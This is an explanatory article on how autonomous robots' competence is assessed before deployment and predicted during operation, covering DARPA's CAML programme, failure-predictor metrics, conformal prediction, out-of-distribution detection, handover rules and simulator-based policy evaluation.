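# Offline Machine Competency and Online Competency Prediction in Autonomous Systems

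## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Offline competency assessment and online competency prediction are two ways of judging how well an autonomous system does its job. Offline assessment uses tests, simulations or recorded runs before deployment, while online prediction uses current sensor data as the system works. These systems are robots, vehicles and software agents that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. People can't determine the limits of such a system from its code, so they have to observe it working.

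As an example, a small wheeled robot crosses a yard using a camera and a trained image classifier that labels each frame "blocked" or "free". In sunny, dry weather, the robot has dealt with obstacles 1,000 times with better than 99 percent accuracy. In rain, it has made only 100 runs, with 80 percent accuracy. These figures come from *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020), in which the defence company BAE Systems gave examples of the records its monitoring software would report to users. Those examples don't cover darkness, but suppose the robot now has to cross the yard at night for the first time.

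The offline assessment of this robot was complete before it left the shed. It is a table with rows for sun and rain but none for night, so it can show at most that the robot performs well by day and is unproven after dark. Even that conclusion requires someone to have sorted the runs by lighting. Pooling all 1,100 runs gives a single figure of about 97 percent, with no indication that it covers only daylight.

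An online predictor works from the dark frame itself. It might estimate a 55 percent chance of a correct classification here and a 90 percent chance a minute later under a street lamp, which no table drawn up in advance can do. But if the engineers built the predictor from the same daytime runs, it has no night data to draw on either, and its 55 percent is an extrapolation. It can more reliably detect that the frame resembles nothing in the training data, which is reason enough for a person to take the controls.

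### Competence, conditions and strategy

The two terms follow Allen's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection*, which tested both kinds of judgement in simulation, partly on a ground robot much like this one. The thesis divides competence into performance, which is the result, and strategy, which is how the system achieves it. Conditions are the features of the environment or task that affect either part, such as darkness, rain or the speed of a target.

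Allen uses "behaviour" to mean the pattern of outputs from a neural network's hidden layers, and "strategy" to mean a cluster of similar patterns. Software finds the clusters, then a person looks through the cases in each one and names it if a name fits. Allen's running example is a program that spots aeroplanes in images by a strategy called "looked for wings".

Allen includes strategy because a high expected success rate inspires less confidence when the system seems to be acting at random. This is a fair point about trust, but it is less clear that strategy belongs in the definition of competence, since a robot can succeed 99 times in 100 even if its route is baffling. The narrower sense of competence, how well a system does a task under given conditions, makes it easier to compare studies.

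Even in that sense, competence is relative. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, tie it to standards that an evaluator sets. An 80 percent success rate in the rain may be enough for a robot that photographs an empty yard but far too low for one that carries luggage among pedestrians. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, in the 2020 conference paper *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, tie it to a goal, a system and an environment. They suggest saying that an agent is proficient "at" a goal for one system in one environment, and proficient "within" a range of systems and environments. The yard robot is proficient at recognising obstacles by day, but it may or may not be proficient within a range that includes night.

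Allen separates offline and online work because they have different practical uses. Offline work shows how conditions, strategies and results are related. Online prediction depends on this knowledge and applies it to the current situation. It can prevent a failure or an unwanted behaviour, and it gives a person the chance to do the task by hand or to keep the system from working under conditions it never trained for.

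### Before, during and after a task

Roboticists usually divide competency assessment by whether it happens before, during or after a task. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich want assessment to work at all three stages, known in the papers as a priori, in situ, and a posteriori or post hoc. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, gives each stage a purpose. Assessment beforehand forecasts performance, assessment during the task lets the robot adapt to changes or take up new goals, and assessment afterwards informs later behaviour and learning. Assessment during the task is online, and the other two kinds are offline. Assessment afterwards counts as offline because the finished run becomes recorded data for the next assessment.

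These papers use the term *self*-assessment, although a separate program often does the assessing. In the yard robot, the obstacle classifier is the system being assessed. The competency predictor is a second model, or just a rule, that estimates whether the classifier will succeed.

The two phases can overlap, since a method designed for use before a mission can also produce an online judgement. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) argues that a forecast made before departure is a poor guide in a changing environment, because the surroundings, the task or other agents may change in ways the forecast could not include. In the paper's method, the agent compares its predictions with what it observes and, when the two diverge, reruns the forecast during the mission.

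The word "online" can cause confusion, because in machine learning "online learning" means that a model keeps updating as new data arrive. In online competency prediction, it means that the judgement happens during operation, whenever the predictor was trained. Engineers usually train the predictor offline and then freeze it. Allen did this partly so that a condition identified during training would keep the same meaning in operation. Aviation Today (2020) reported that BAE's software interacts with the system it monitors only during training, and that in use it needs nothing beyond the same sensor data.

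Some competency predictors keep learning during operation. The robot in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) checks whether its surroundings are familiar. If they are not, it asks a person about its competence and updates its record with the answer. After feedback in one corridor, it could generalise to others. A frozen predictor on the yard robot would stay the same however many nights the robot worked.

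### How offline work enters operation

There are four main routes from the test bench to the field.

1. Software looks up the stored cases that most resemble the present one and reports how the system did in them, as Allen's does with images.
2. Engineers train a second model on the system's past successes and failures and run it alongside, an approach that Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace back to before the breakthrough of deep learning.
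3. Engineers compute a warning score on recorded successful runs and set the alarm threshold high enough that few such runs would trip it, as in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025).
4. The operator restricts the system to stated conditions, its operational design domain, which for the yard robot could mean staying in after sunset.

A second model needs examples of failure to learn from, and a good robot in easy tests may supply very few. A threshold can be set without them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, fits its thresholds to normal runs only. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does the same, and its threshold also varies over the course of a run, following the profile of the normal runs. However, the promised limit on false alarms holds strictly only while conditions in use match those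 of the recorded runs, and on a first night they clearly don't. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

The routes can also be combined. Rahman and colleagues describe a mobile robot that used its pedestrian detector's record from earlier visits to a place to predict how well the detector would perform there. The prediction determined whether the robot could drive itself.

### The DARPA programme

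Allen's vocabulary grew out of Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a research programme announced in January 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) criticized autonomous systems for giving no real-time feedback when weather or lighting made their competency rise and fall.

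Jiangying Zhou, a programme manager at the agency, gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars at night in the rain. One car tells people from objects in those conditions with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. Both records are offline assessments. The only online step is for the car to detect that it is dark and wet and look up the record for those conditions.

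According to DARPA's *CAML* page, the programme also sought systems with knowledge of their abilities, the conditions under which they learned them, their strategies, and the situations those strategies suit. Commanders were to use this knowledge to plan missions and decide how much autonomy to grant.

Four companies won contracts in September and October 2019, totalling $20.9 million according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. Raytheon BBN received $6 million, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging $5.4 million, BAE Systems $4.9 million and SRI International $4.7 million (these figures are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than the total). The programme was planned to include three years of research and a year of demonstrations. BAE built its software, MindfuL, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and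 Allen was the project's principal investigator. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

Rahman and colleagues describe several models from before CAML that predicted the failures of vision software, including a general warning system called *alert*. Allen presents the combined online prediction of conditions, strategy and performance as new.

### How to score a predictor

Suppose the yard robot makes 100 night runs with a predictor on board, and nobody acts on the warnings, so we can see how each run ends without intervention. The counts are invented.

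| | Robot failed | Robot succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor warned | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| No warning | 5 | 68 | 73 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The predictor was right in 83 runs, the 15 failures it flagged and the 68 successes it let pass. That is only three more than if it had always predicted success, because the robot succeeded in 80 runs. Any accuracy figure needs to be compared with the base rate, which is how often the system succeeds or fails overall. Allen's performance predictor was right on 68 percent of test images, which is better than a coin toss, but the classifier it was assessing was right on 69 percent, so always predicting that the classifier was right would have been slightly more accurate.

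Measuring failures and successes separately is more informative. The predictor caught 15 of 20 failures, a true-alarm rate of 75 percent. It also warned in 12 of the 80 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 15 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a warning to get "balanced accuracy", which here is (0.75 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.80. The tape scores 0.5 because it catches no failures and gives no warnings in successful runs.

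These rates apply to one alarm threshold. With a lower threshold, the predictor catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

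If the predictor has only two scores, "warn" and "don't warn", the table is enough to calculate the area under the ROC curve. Pairing each failure with each success gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 15 × 68 = 1,020 pairs, the success has the higher score in 5 × 12 = 60, and the remaining 520 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,020 + 260) / 1,600 = 0.80.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every stated risk by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the new numbers would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30 percent of the runs with a stated failure risk of 30 percent should fail. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a predictor that gives 20 percent for every night run is perfectly calibrated on these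 counts but doesn't show which of those runs are more likely to fail.

The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is the average, over all runs, of the squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The constant forecast of 20 percent scores 0.16. If the predictor in the table gives 56 percent when it warns and 7 percent otherwise, close to the true frequencies in each row, it scores 0.11. If it instead gives 100 percent with each warning and zero otherwise, each of its 17 mistakes adds a full point to the sum and it scores 0.17, worse than the constant forecast. The warnings and the AUROC of 0.80 are the same in both cases, so the worse score is due to overconfidence alone.

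None of these measures accounts for lead time, the interval between a warning and the failure it predicts. A warning one second before a collision counts as a true alarm in the table, but it is no use to an operator who needs five seconds to reach the joystick. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* therefore also reports a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit for later detection. If the 15 warnings came, on average, halfway through the run, they would earn half credit and the score would fall from 0.80 to about 0.61. Early warnings alone don't produce a high score, since an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run, successful or not, catches all 20 failures as early as possible but scores only 0.5.

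## What probability theory allows each kind of assessment to show

A system's overall success rate is an average over the conditions it works in. To calculate it, take the share of runs in each condition, multiply by the success rate in that condition, and add up the products:

overall success = sum over conditions of (share of runs × success rate)

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 980 of 1,000 test runs by day and in 60 of 100 at night. Its overall success rate in testing is 1,040 out of 1,100, or 94.5 percent. If the operator then uses it at night for half its runs, its overall success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79, or 79 percent, even though its daytime and nighttime rates are the same as in testing.

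An offline assessment can get this right if the testers recorded the lighting and someone can forecast how often the robot will work at night. An online predictor with a light sensor needs no forecast. It estimates a 98 percent chance of success for each day run and 60 percent for each night run, which averages 79 percent when half the runs are at night. Because it registers only whether it is dark, it can't tell which night runs will succeed. Its AUROC on this mix would still be a respectable 0.79 or so, purely because nearly all the failures happen at night and most of the successes by day.

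The night success rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, which would put overall success between 74 and 84 percent.

Now suppose the robot also runs in fog, where nobody has tested it. Neither kind of assessment has a success rate for fog. If fog accounts for a tenth of all runs and the rest divide evenly between clear days and clear nights, overall success could be anywhere from 71 percent, if every foggy run fails, to 81 percent, if every one succeeds. The day-or-night predictor has no category for fog, so on a foggy afternoon it would report the daytime rate of 98 percent.

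### What a clean test record can prove

A test record without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3 percent. One failure in those runs would raise it to about 0.47 percent.

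*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. For the case with no failures, it uses the same equation, solved for distance: n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

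Because real cars fail, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must be driven to estimate their failure rate to within 20 percent, and how far to show that the rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. For the second distance, they assumed 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
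|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 200 times the human rate.

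This arithmetic uses no information about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects that any developer would gather plenty of evidence about a vehicle before it reaches the road. The researcher and colleagues instead calculate how much the driving adds to the confidence gained from that earlier evidence. This approach seems more realistic, but its conclusion depends heavily on how good the earlier evidence was, and the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

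The rule of three also assumes that p is the same in every run, so the system and its conditions have to stay fixed. If engineers retrain the robot after 600 clean runs, those runs are evidence only about the earlier version. If all 1,000 runs took place by day, the bound of 0.3 percent applies only to daytime runs. The standard of comparison can also change. Kalra and Paddock point out that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

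The same rule applies to online predictors, except that n is the number of failures. To show that a predictor misses at most 10 percent of failures, engineers need about 30 failures, and the predictor has to catch them all. If the robot fails in 1 percent of runs, collecting 30 failures takes about 3,000 runs.

### Estimating accuracy in new conditions without labels

Engineers may want to estimate a robot's success rate under new conditions from the data it records in use, but this data usually lacks labels, which are the correct answers. For example, the robot may store thousands of camera frames from a new site without anyone having marked which ones show an obstacle.

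Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this gap makes it impossible to determine accuracy in the new conditions without assuming something about the change or the classifier. Their proof allows the estimator perfect knowledge of the labelled data from the old conditions and the unlabelled inputs from the new ones. For an arbitrary classifier, this knowledge determines the new accuracy only if it also determines how labels depend on inputs in the new conditions, which it doesn't if the change can be of any kind.

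For example, suppose a classifier calls a frame "blocked" if it contains a dark shape and "free" otherwise. Of 100 test frames, 20 show an obstacle, and 18 of those contain a dark shape. The other 80 show a free path, and 8 of those contain a dark shape, perhaps a shadow. The classifier is therefore right on 18 + 72 = 90 frames. At a new site, half of all frames contain a dark shape. How accurate is the classifier there?

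- Perhaps a dark shape is an obstacle just as often as before, and there are simply more dark shapes. This is covariate shift. The classifier is right on 18/26 of the frames with a dark shape and 72/74 of the others, so its accuracy falls to 83 percent.
- Perhaps there are more obstacles, but blocked and free paths each look the way they did. This is label shift. Half the frames must now show obstacles, and accuracy stays at 90 percent.
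- Perhaps the new site has trees and every dark shape is a shadow. Every "blocked" is then wrong, and accuracy can't exceed 50 percent.

The unlabelled frames are identical in all three cases. Garg and colleagues make the same point with bell curves, where any method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift estimates it incorrectly under label shift, and vice versa.

They nevertheless proposed a practical method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test frames below it equals the known error rate, which is 10 percent for this classifier. The share of new frames below the threshold is the estimated error rate. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but their theorem implies that the method has to fail on some changes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*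 (2026) explains that such failures can arise when confidence stops tracking accuracy, or when models agree with each other more often while being consistently wrong.

More recent work relaxes the assumptions without removing them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the problem under strong assumptions about the source of a change, and it treats population changes and data faults jointly. For a robot, that could mean distinguishing a darker yard from a dirty lens. The surest way to find the accuracy at the new site is to label some frames from it. A hundred labeled frames would give the accuracy to within about ten percentage points.

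### When a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs

A more modest aim is to recognize that an input is unfamiliar and stop, but even this isn't always possible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that train only on familiar data but must then handle any unfamiliar data. They asked whether a single training method could approach the best achievable performance as its training data grow, for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources.

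A detector generally cannot learn the best way to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when the two overlap. If the same grey frame could come from an ordinary dusk or from the edge of a fog bank, the best decision depends on how common each source is, and the training data contain nothing about fog. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can fail even when the two never overlap, because a finite set of training frames leaves gaps, any of which could contain unfamiliar inputs. They found that detection can succeed in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in content and style, but concluded that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

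In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) required only that a detector eventually succeed in each case, not that a fixed amount of data be enough for every case. Lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was still not sufficient, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates the two kinds of input, or if they don't overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly. If the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how much data they need. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on popular benchmarks partly because those benchmarks have a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Thick white fog would probably leave such a gap too, but nightfall doesn't because the images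 darken gradually.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that adjusting a detector's threshold to recent inputs, an obvious response to gradual change, also has a limit. A robot's recent unlabelled frames can look the same whether the odd ones are harmless drift or inputs the detector should flag. The detector sets the same threshold in both cases, so it either raises too many false alarms in the first or misses inputs in the second. The paper's own method keeps false alarms down but allows the misses.

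Unfamiliarity is an imperfect predictor of failure. The robot might cross a yard full of autumn leaves without trouble even if it has never seen one before.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's rough measure of uncertainty into a range, or a set of possible answers, that contains the true answer at a guaranteed rate. It needs no assumptions about how good the model is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version for practitioners. It has four steps. Suppose a trained model predicts how long the delivery robot will take to cross the yard.

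1. Engineers choose a score that is larger when prediction and outcome disagree more. Here it is the error in seconds.
2. They calculate the score for runs that played no part in training the model, known as calibration runs. Suppose there are 99.
3. They sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. With α = 0.1 that is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 4 seconds.
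4. For each new run, they report every outcome whose score would be no larger than this. If the model predicts 30 seconds, the range is 26 to 34.

The new run's true time falls within the range with a probability of at least 90 percent. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why by ranking the runs' errors. If the new run and the 99 calibration runs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability, the new run's error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 lowest.

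Several robot systems use this procedure to set their alarm thresholds. With 99 successful runs and the threshold at the 95th smallest warning score, a new successful run has at most a 5 percent chance of setting off the alarm. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a score of pure random noise would satisfy it just as well and would catch almost no failures. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that the guarantee for ranges and sets always holds, even when a poor score makes them useless.

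#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent is an average over everything that could have varied, including which 99 runs the engineers happened to collect. For one particular set of runs, the long-run figure could easily be 86 or 94 percent.

The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Only about 9 percent of the delivery robot's test runs were at night, so ranges that were right on every day run and wrong on every night run would still meet a 90 percent guarantee. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. A model that has memorised 90 percent of the cases it will meet reaches 90 percent coverage by getting those right, while failing on every new one.

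No method can fix this completely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that when inputs vary continuously, a method whose guarantee holds for each exact input, whatever the data are like, must give uselessly wide ranges. With a 90 percent guarantee, the range for any given input would be infinitely wide at least 90 percent of the time. This is because no exact input occurs twice, so the robot could behave very differently at one particular light level without this showing up in the calibration data.

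Engineers can, however, get a guarantee for each of a few groups chosen in advance. They can sort calibration runs into day and night and calculate a threshold for each, and the 90 percent guarantee then holds within both. Each group needs at least nine calibration runs for a 90 percent guarantee and 19 for 95 percent. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the threshold becomes infinite. For fog, which has no runs, the range would cover every possible crossing time, which is unhelpful but less misleading than 98 percent.

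#### When conditions change

If the robot moves to a different mix of conditions, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. Under covariate shift, engineers can restore it by giving more weight to calibration runs from conditions that are now more common. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that the guarantee is exact if the weights are known, but depends on the quality of the estimates if engineers have to estimate them. The method also requires that any condition the robot meets in use could have appeared in calibration. If no calibration runs were foggy, for example, reweighting can't provide evidence about fog.

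*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) summarises another result, which bounds the loss of coverage even when nobody can specify how the data have changed. In its simplest form, the bound is the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The delivery robot's share of night runs rises from 9 to 50 percent. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.41, so a 90 percent coverage guarantee falls to 49 percent. If conditions are entirely new, the distance is 1 and no guarantee remains.

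Actual coverage can be higher than the theoretical minimum. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems with a target of 88 percent, then tested it on material increasingly unlike those problems. Coverage stayed well above the minimum even on very hard science questions. This result is encouraging, but the minimum is a worst case, and a margin measured on exam questions doesn't carry over to a robot operating in fog.

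Zhou and colleagues avoid assumptions about the change by collecting a small labelled sample from the new conditions. They use one part to train an "audit" model, in effect a competency predictor, that predicts where the old model will be wrong, and the other part to calibrate the results. This restores the average guarantee whatever the change was, and in their experiments it also improved coverage on the harder cases. However, the method requires new labels, and the guarantee lasts only until conditions change again.

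Acting on a prediction can change the conditions the prediction was based on. If the robot slows down whenever the predicted range is wide, its crossing times no longer resemble those of the calibration runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem in groups of agents that adjust their safety margins as they operate. Each adjustment changes the agents' behavior and may invalidate the guarantee behind the margins, so the method has to correct for the resulting shift.

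### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a robot fails in 1 percent of its runs, and its predictor catches 90 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In 10,000 runs, the predictor catches 90 of the 100 failures and also warns in 495 of the 9,900 successful runs. So 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15 percent, are correct.

The cause is the base rate of failure. With the same predictor on a robot that fails in 20 percent of its runs, 1,800 of 2,200 warnings (82 percent) would be correct. AUROC would not show this difference, because it compares failures with successes regardless of how many there are of each. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent, without losing any detections, for even half the warnings to be correct at a 1 percent failure rate.

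Warnings that are usually wrong can still be informative. The chance of failure is 1 percent overall, 15 percent after a warning, and about 0.1 percent without one (10 of 9,415 runs). Whether a 15 percent chance of failure justifies calling a human depends on how bad the failure would be and how well the human would do.

### When to hand over to a human

Let p be the probability that the system will fail at the task and q the probability that a human would fail at it. Let L be the loss from a failure and h the cost of asking the human. If the system carries on, the expected loss is pL. If it hands over, the operator pays h for certain and still expects to lose qL. The system should therefore hand over when

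pL > h + qL

or, dividing by L, when p > q + h/L. With L = 100, h = 2 and q = 0.05, the right-hand side of the first inequality is 2 + 5 = 7, so the system should hand over whenever its chance of failure is above 7 percent. The delivery robot should ask for help at night, when p is 40 percent, and carry on by day, when p is 2 percent.

A 15 percent chance of failure after a warning is also above the threshold, so acting on warnings lowers the expected cost even though most of them are false. Over the 10,000 runs, never asking for help costs 100 × 100 = 10,000. Handing over after every warning costs 585 × 7 = 4,095, plus 1,000 for the ten missed failures, for a total of 5,095. Handing over every run would cost 70,000.

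These savings depend on the human. If q were 15 percent instead of 5, each handover would cost 17 and the total would rise to 10,945, which is worse than having no alarm at all. The break-even point is a human failure rate of about 13 percent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the reliability of system and human together as

(share kept × system's success on it) + (share handed over × human's success on it)

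For the delivery robot with half its runs at night, this is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 96.5 percent, up from 79 percent. But a good predictor hands over the hard cases, and Chatrath and colleagues point out that the human's success rate on those may differ from the rate on ordinary ones. A person steering by camera may also see poorly at night. So q has to come from experiments that measure how people perform after a handover. Chatrath and colleagues also require engineers to settle on the handover rule first and then test it on cases they did not use to choose it.

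The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If a predictor reports a tenth of the real risk, it reports the 15 percent risk after a warning as 1.5 percent, and the robot never asks for help.

*Removable Defects* (2026) points out that no threshold can make up for a blind spot that the predictor shares with the system. The rule above is a version of Chow's rule, under which a system declines to decide when its chance of error is too high relative to the loss from declining. This is the best possible policy for the information available, but a predictor with the same blind spot lacks the information it needs to detect the danger. Suppose the robot's camera can't pick up a glass door and its predictor uses the same camera. The predictor estimates the risk at 1 percent, the expected loss of 1 is well below 7, and the robot drives into the glass. A sonar sensor could prevent the collision by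 detecting the door.

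## Experiments on how well tests before deployment forecast real performance

Researchers check a forecast of a robot's performance by running the physical robot and comparing its results with the forecast. Most of this work uses robot arms that pick up and move objects. A learned program, called a policy, controls the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The forecast can come from earlier trials on physical robots, from a conventional simulator in which engineers program the objects and physics, or from a world model, a neural network that generates the camera images the robot would see.

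### Ranking policies, estimating success rates and predicting single runs

A forecast can rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong, and it can get both right without predicting the outcomes of individual runs. In an invented example, engineers run four policies 100 times each on a real robot and repeat every run in a simulator from the same starting position.

| Policy | Real successes | Simulated successes | Real successes where the simulation succeeded | Real successes where the simulation failed |
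|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 18 of 30 | 42 of 70 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 |

The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, and its success rates have a Pearson correlation (r) of exactly 1 with the real ones. Pearson's r is 1 when pairs of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. But the simulated rates are half the real ones, so anyone who relied on them would expect policy D to fail more often than it succeeds.

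The simulator predicted the success of individual real runs no better than chance. Policy D succeeded in 80 percent of the real runs where the simulation succeeded and in 80 percent of those where it failed, and the other policies show the same pattern. The AUROC within each policy is 0.5. Pooling all 400 runs raises it to 0.55, but only because the better policies succeed more often both in simulation and in reality.

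A developer choosing between two versions of a policy only needs to know which performs better. An operator deciding whether to deploy a policy needs to know its success rate, and a robot deciding whether to attempt a task needs a prediction for that particular run.

### Trials on physical robots

Physical trials avoid simulation error, but they are slow. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials. With 18 successes in 30, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 77 percent, too wide to distinguish most competing policies. The paper also describes several remedies. One system resets the workspace and classifies outcomes automatically. RoboArena, a network of evaluators who all use the same robot platform, compares policies in pairs.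 Sequential tests let researchers stop as soon as a difference is clear, without invalidating the statistics.

Badithela and colleagues' own method, SureSim, combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Engineers draw a random sample of conditions, simulate all of them, and run the real robot in a random subset. The estimate is then

real success rate ≈ average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

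Suppose the robot succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials (60 percent) and in 36 of the 50 simulations of those same trials (72 percent), while the success rate over all simulated runs is 70 percent. The estimated real success rate is then 70 + (60 − 72) = 58 percent. The difference in parentheses corrects the simulator's average bias, however large, and the paper's confidence intervals remain valid for small samples.

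Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a policy trained for a single task and on π0, a general-purpose policy that they fine-tuned on several tasks. The method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer hardware trials to reach similarly tight bounds. The saving is modest because it depends on how well the simulator predicts single runs. If real and simulated outcomes vary by about the same amount, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only when their run-by-run correlation is above 0.5. The simulator in the invented table would make the estimate less precise, despite its perfect ranking. In one case in the paper, the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help.

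### Conventional simulators

SIMPLER is the best-known attempt to make a conventional simulator predict real performance. According to Badithela and colleagues, it matches the simulated robot's dynamics to the real robot's and edits the images to look like the real scene. They report that its rankings of general-purpose policies matched the real rankings.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got a much weaker result in *WorldEval* with RoboTwin, a simulator that models the two-armed robot in their laboratory. They applied SIMPLER's techniques to narrow the visual gap. The policies had to place a cup, strike a block and hand a block from one arm to the other. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged only 0.41 over the three tasks, compared with 0.94 when they used their own world model instead of RoboTwin.

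This comparison favours the world model, which its inventors were promoting, and covers only four policies. By the standard approximation, even the world model's correlation of 0.96 on the cup task has a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.999. The world model did better on all three tasks, which is some evidence in its favour, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

### Learned world models

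A test in a world model starts with a real photograph of the workspace. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the images that would follow, and the policy chooses its next movement based on those images. This repeats for a fixed time, and then a person or another AI model scores the video. The main advantage is that nobody has to build 3D models of the objects or specify their friction.

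In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. Over the whole study, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. The simulated success rates ranked the eight versions accurately and rose with the real rates, but were consistently lower.

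WorldEval generates video from the policy's internal representation of a movement instead of from the movement commands. Li and colleagues ran 40 trials per task on five tasks, with more than 1,000 real trials in total, and had Gemini 2.0 judge whether each video showed a success. They aim to preserve the ranking of policies, not to replicate individual runs.

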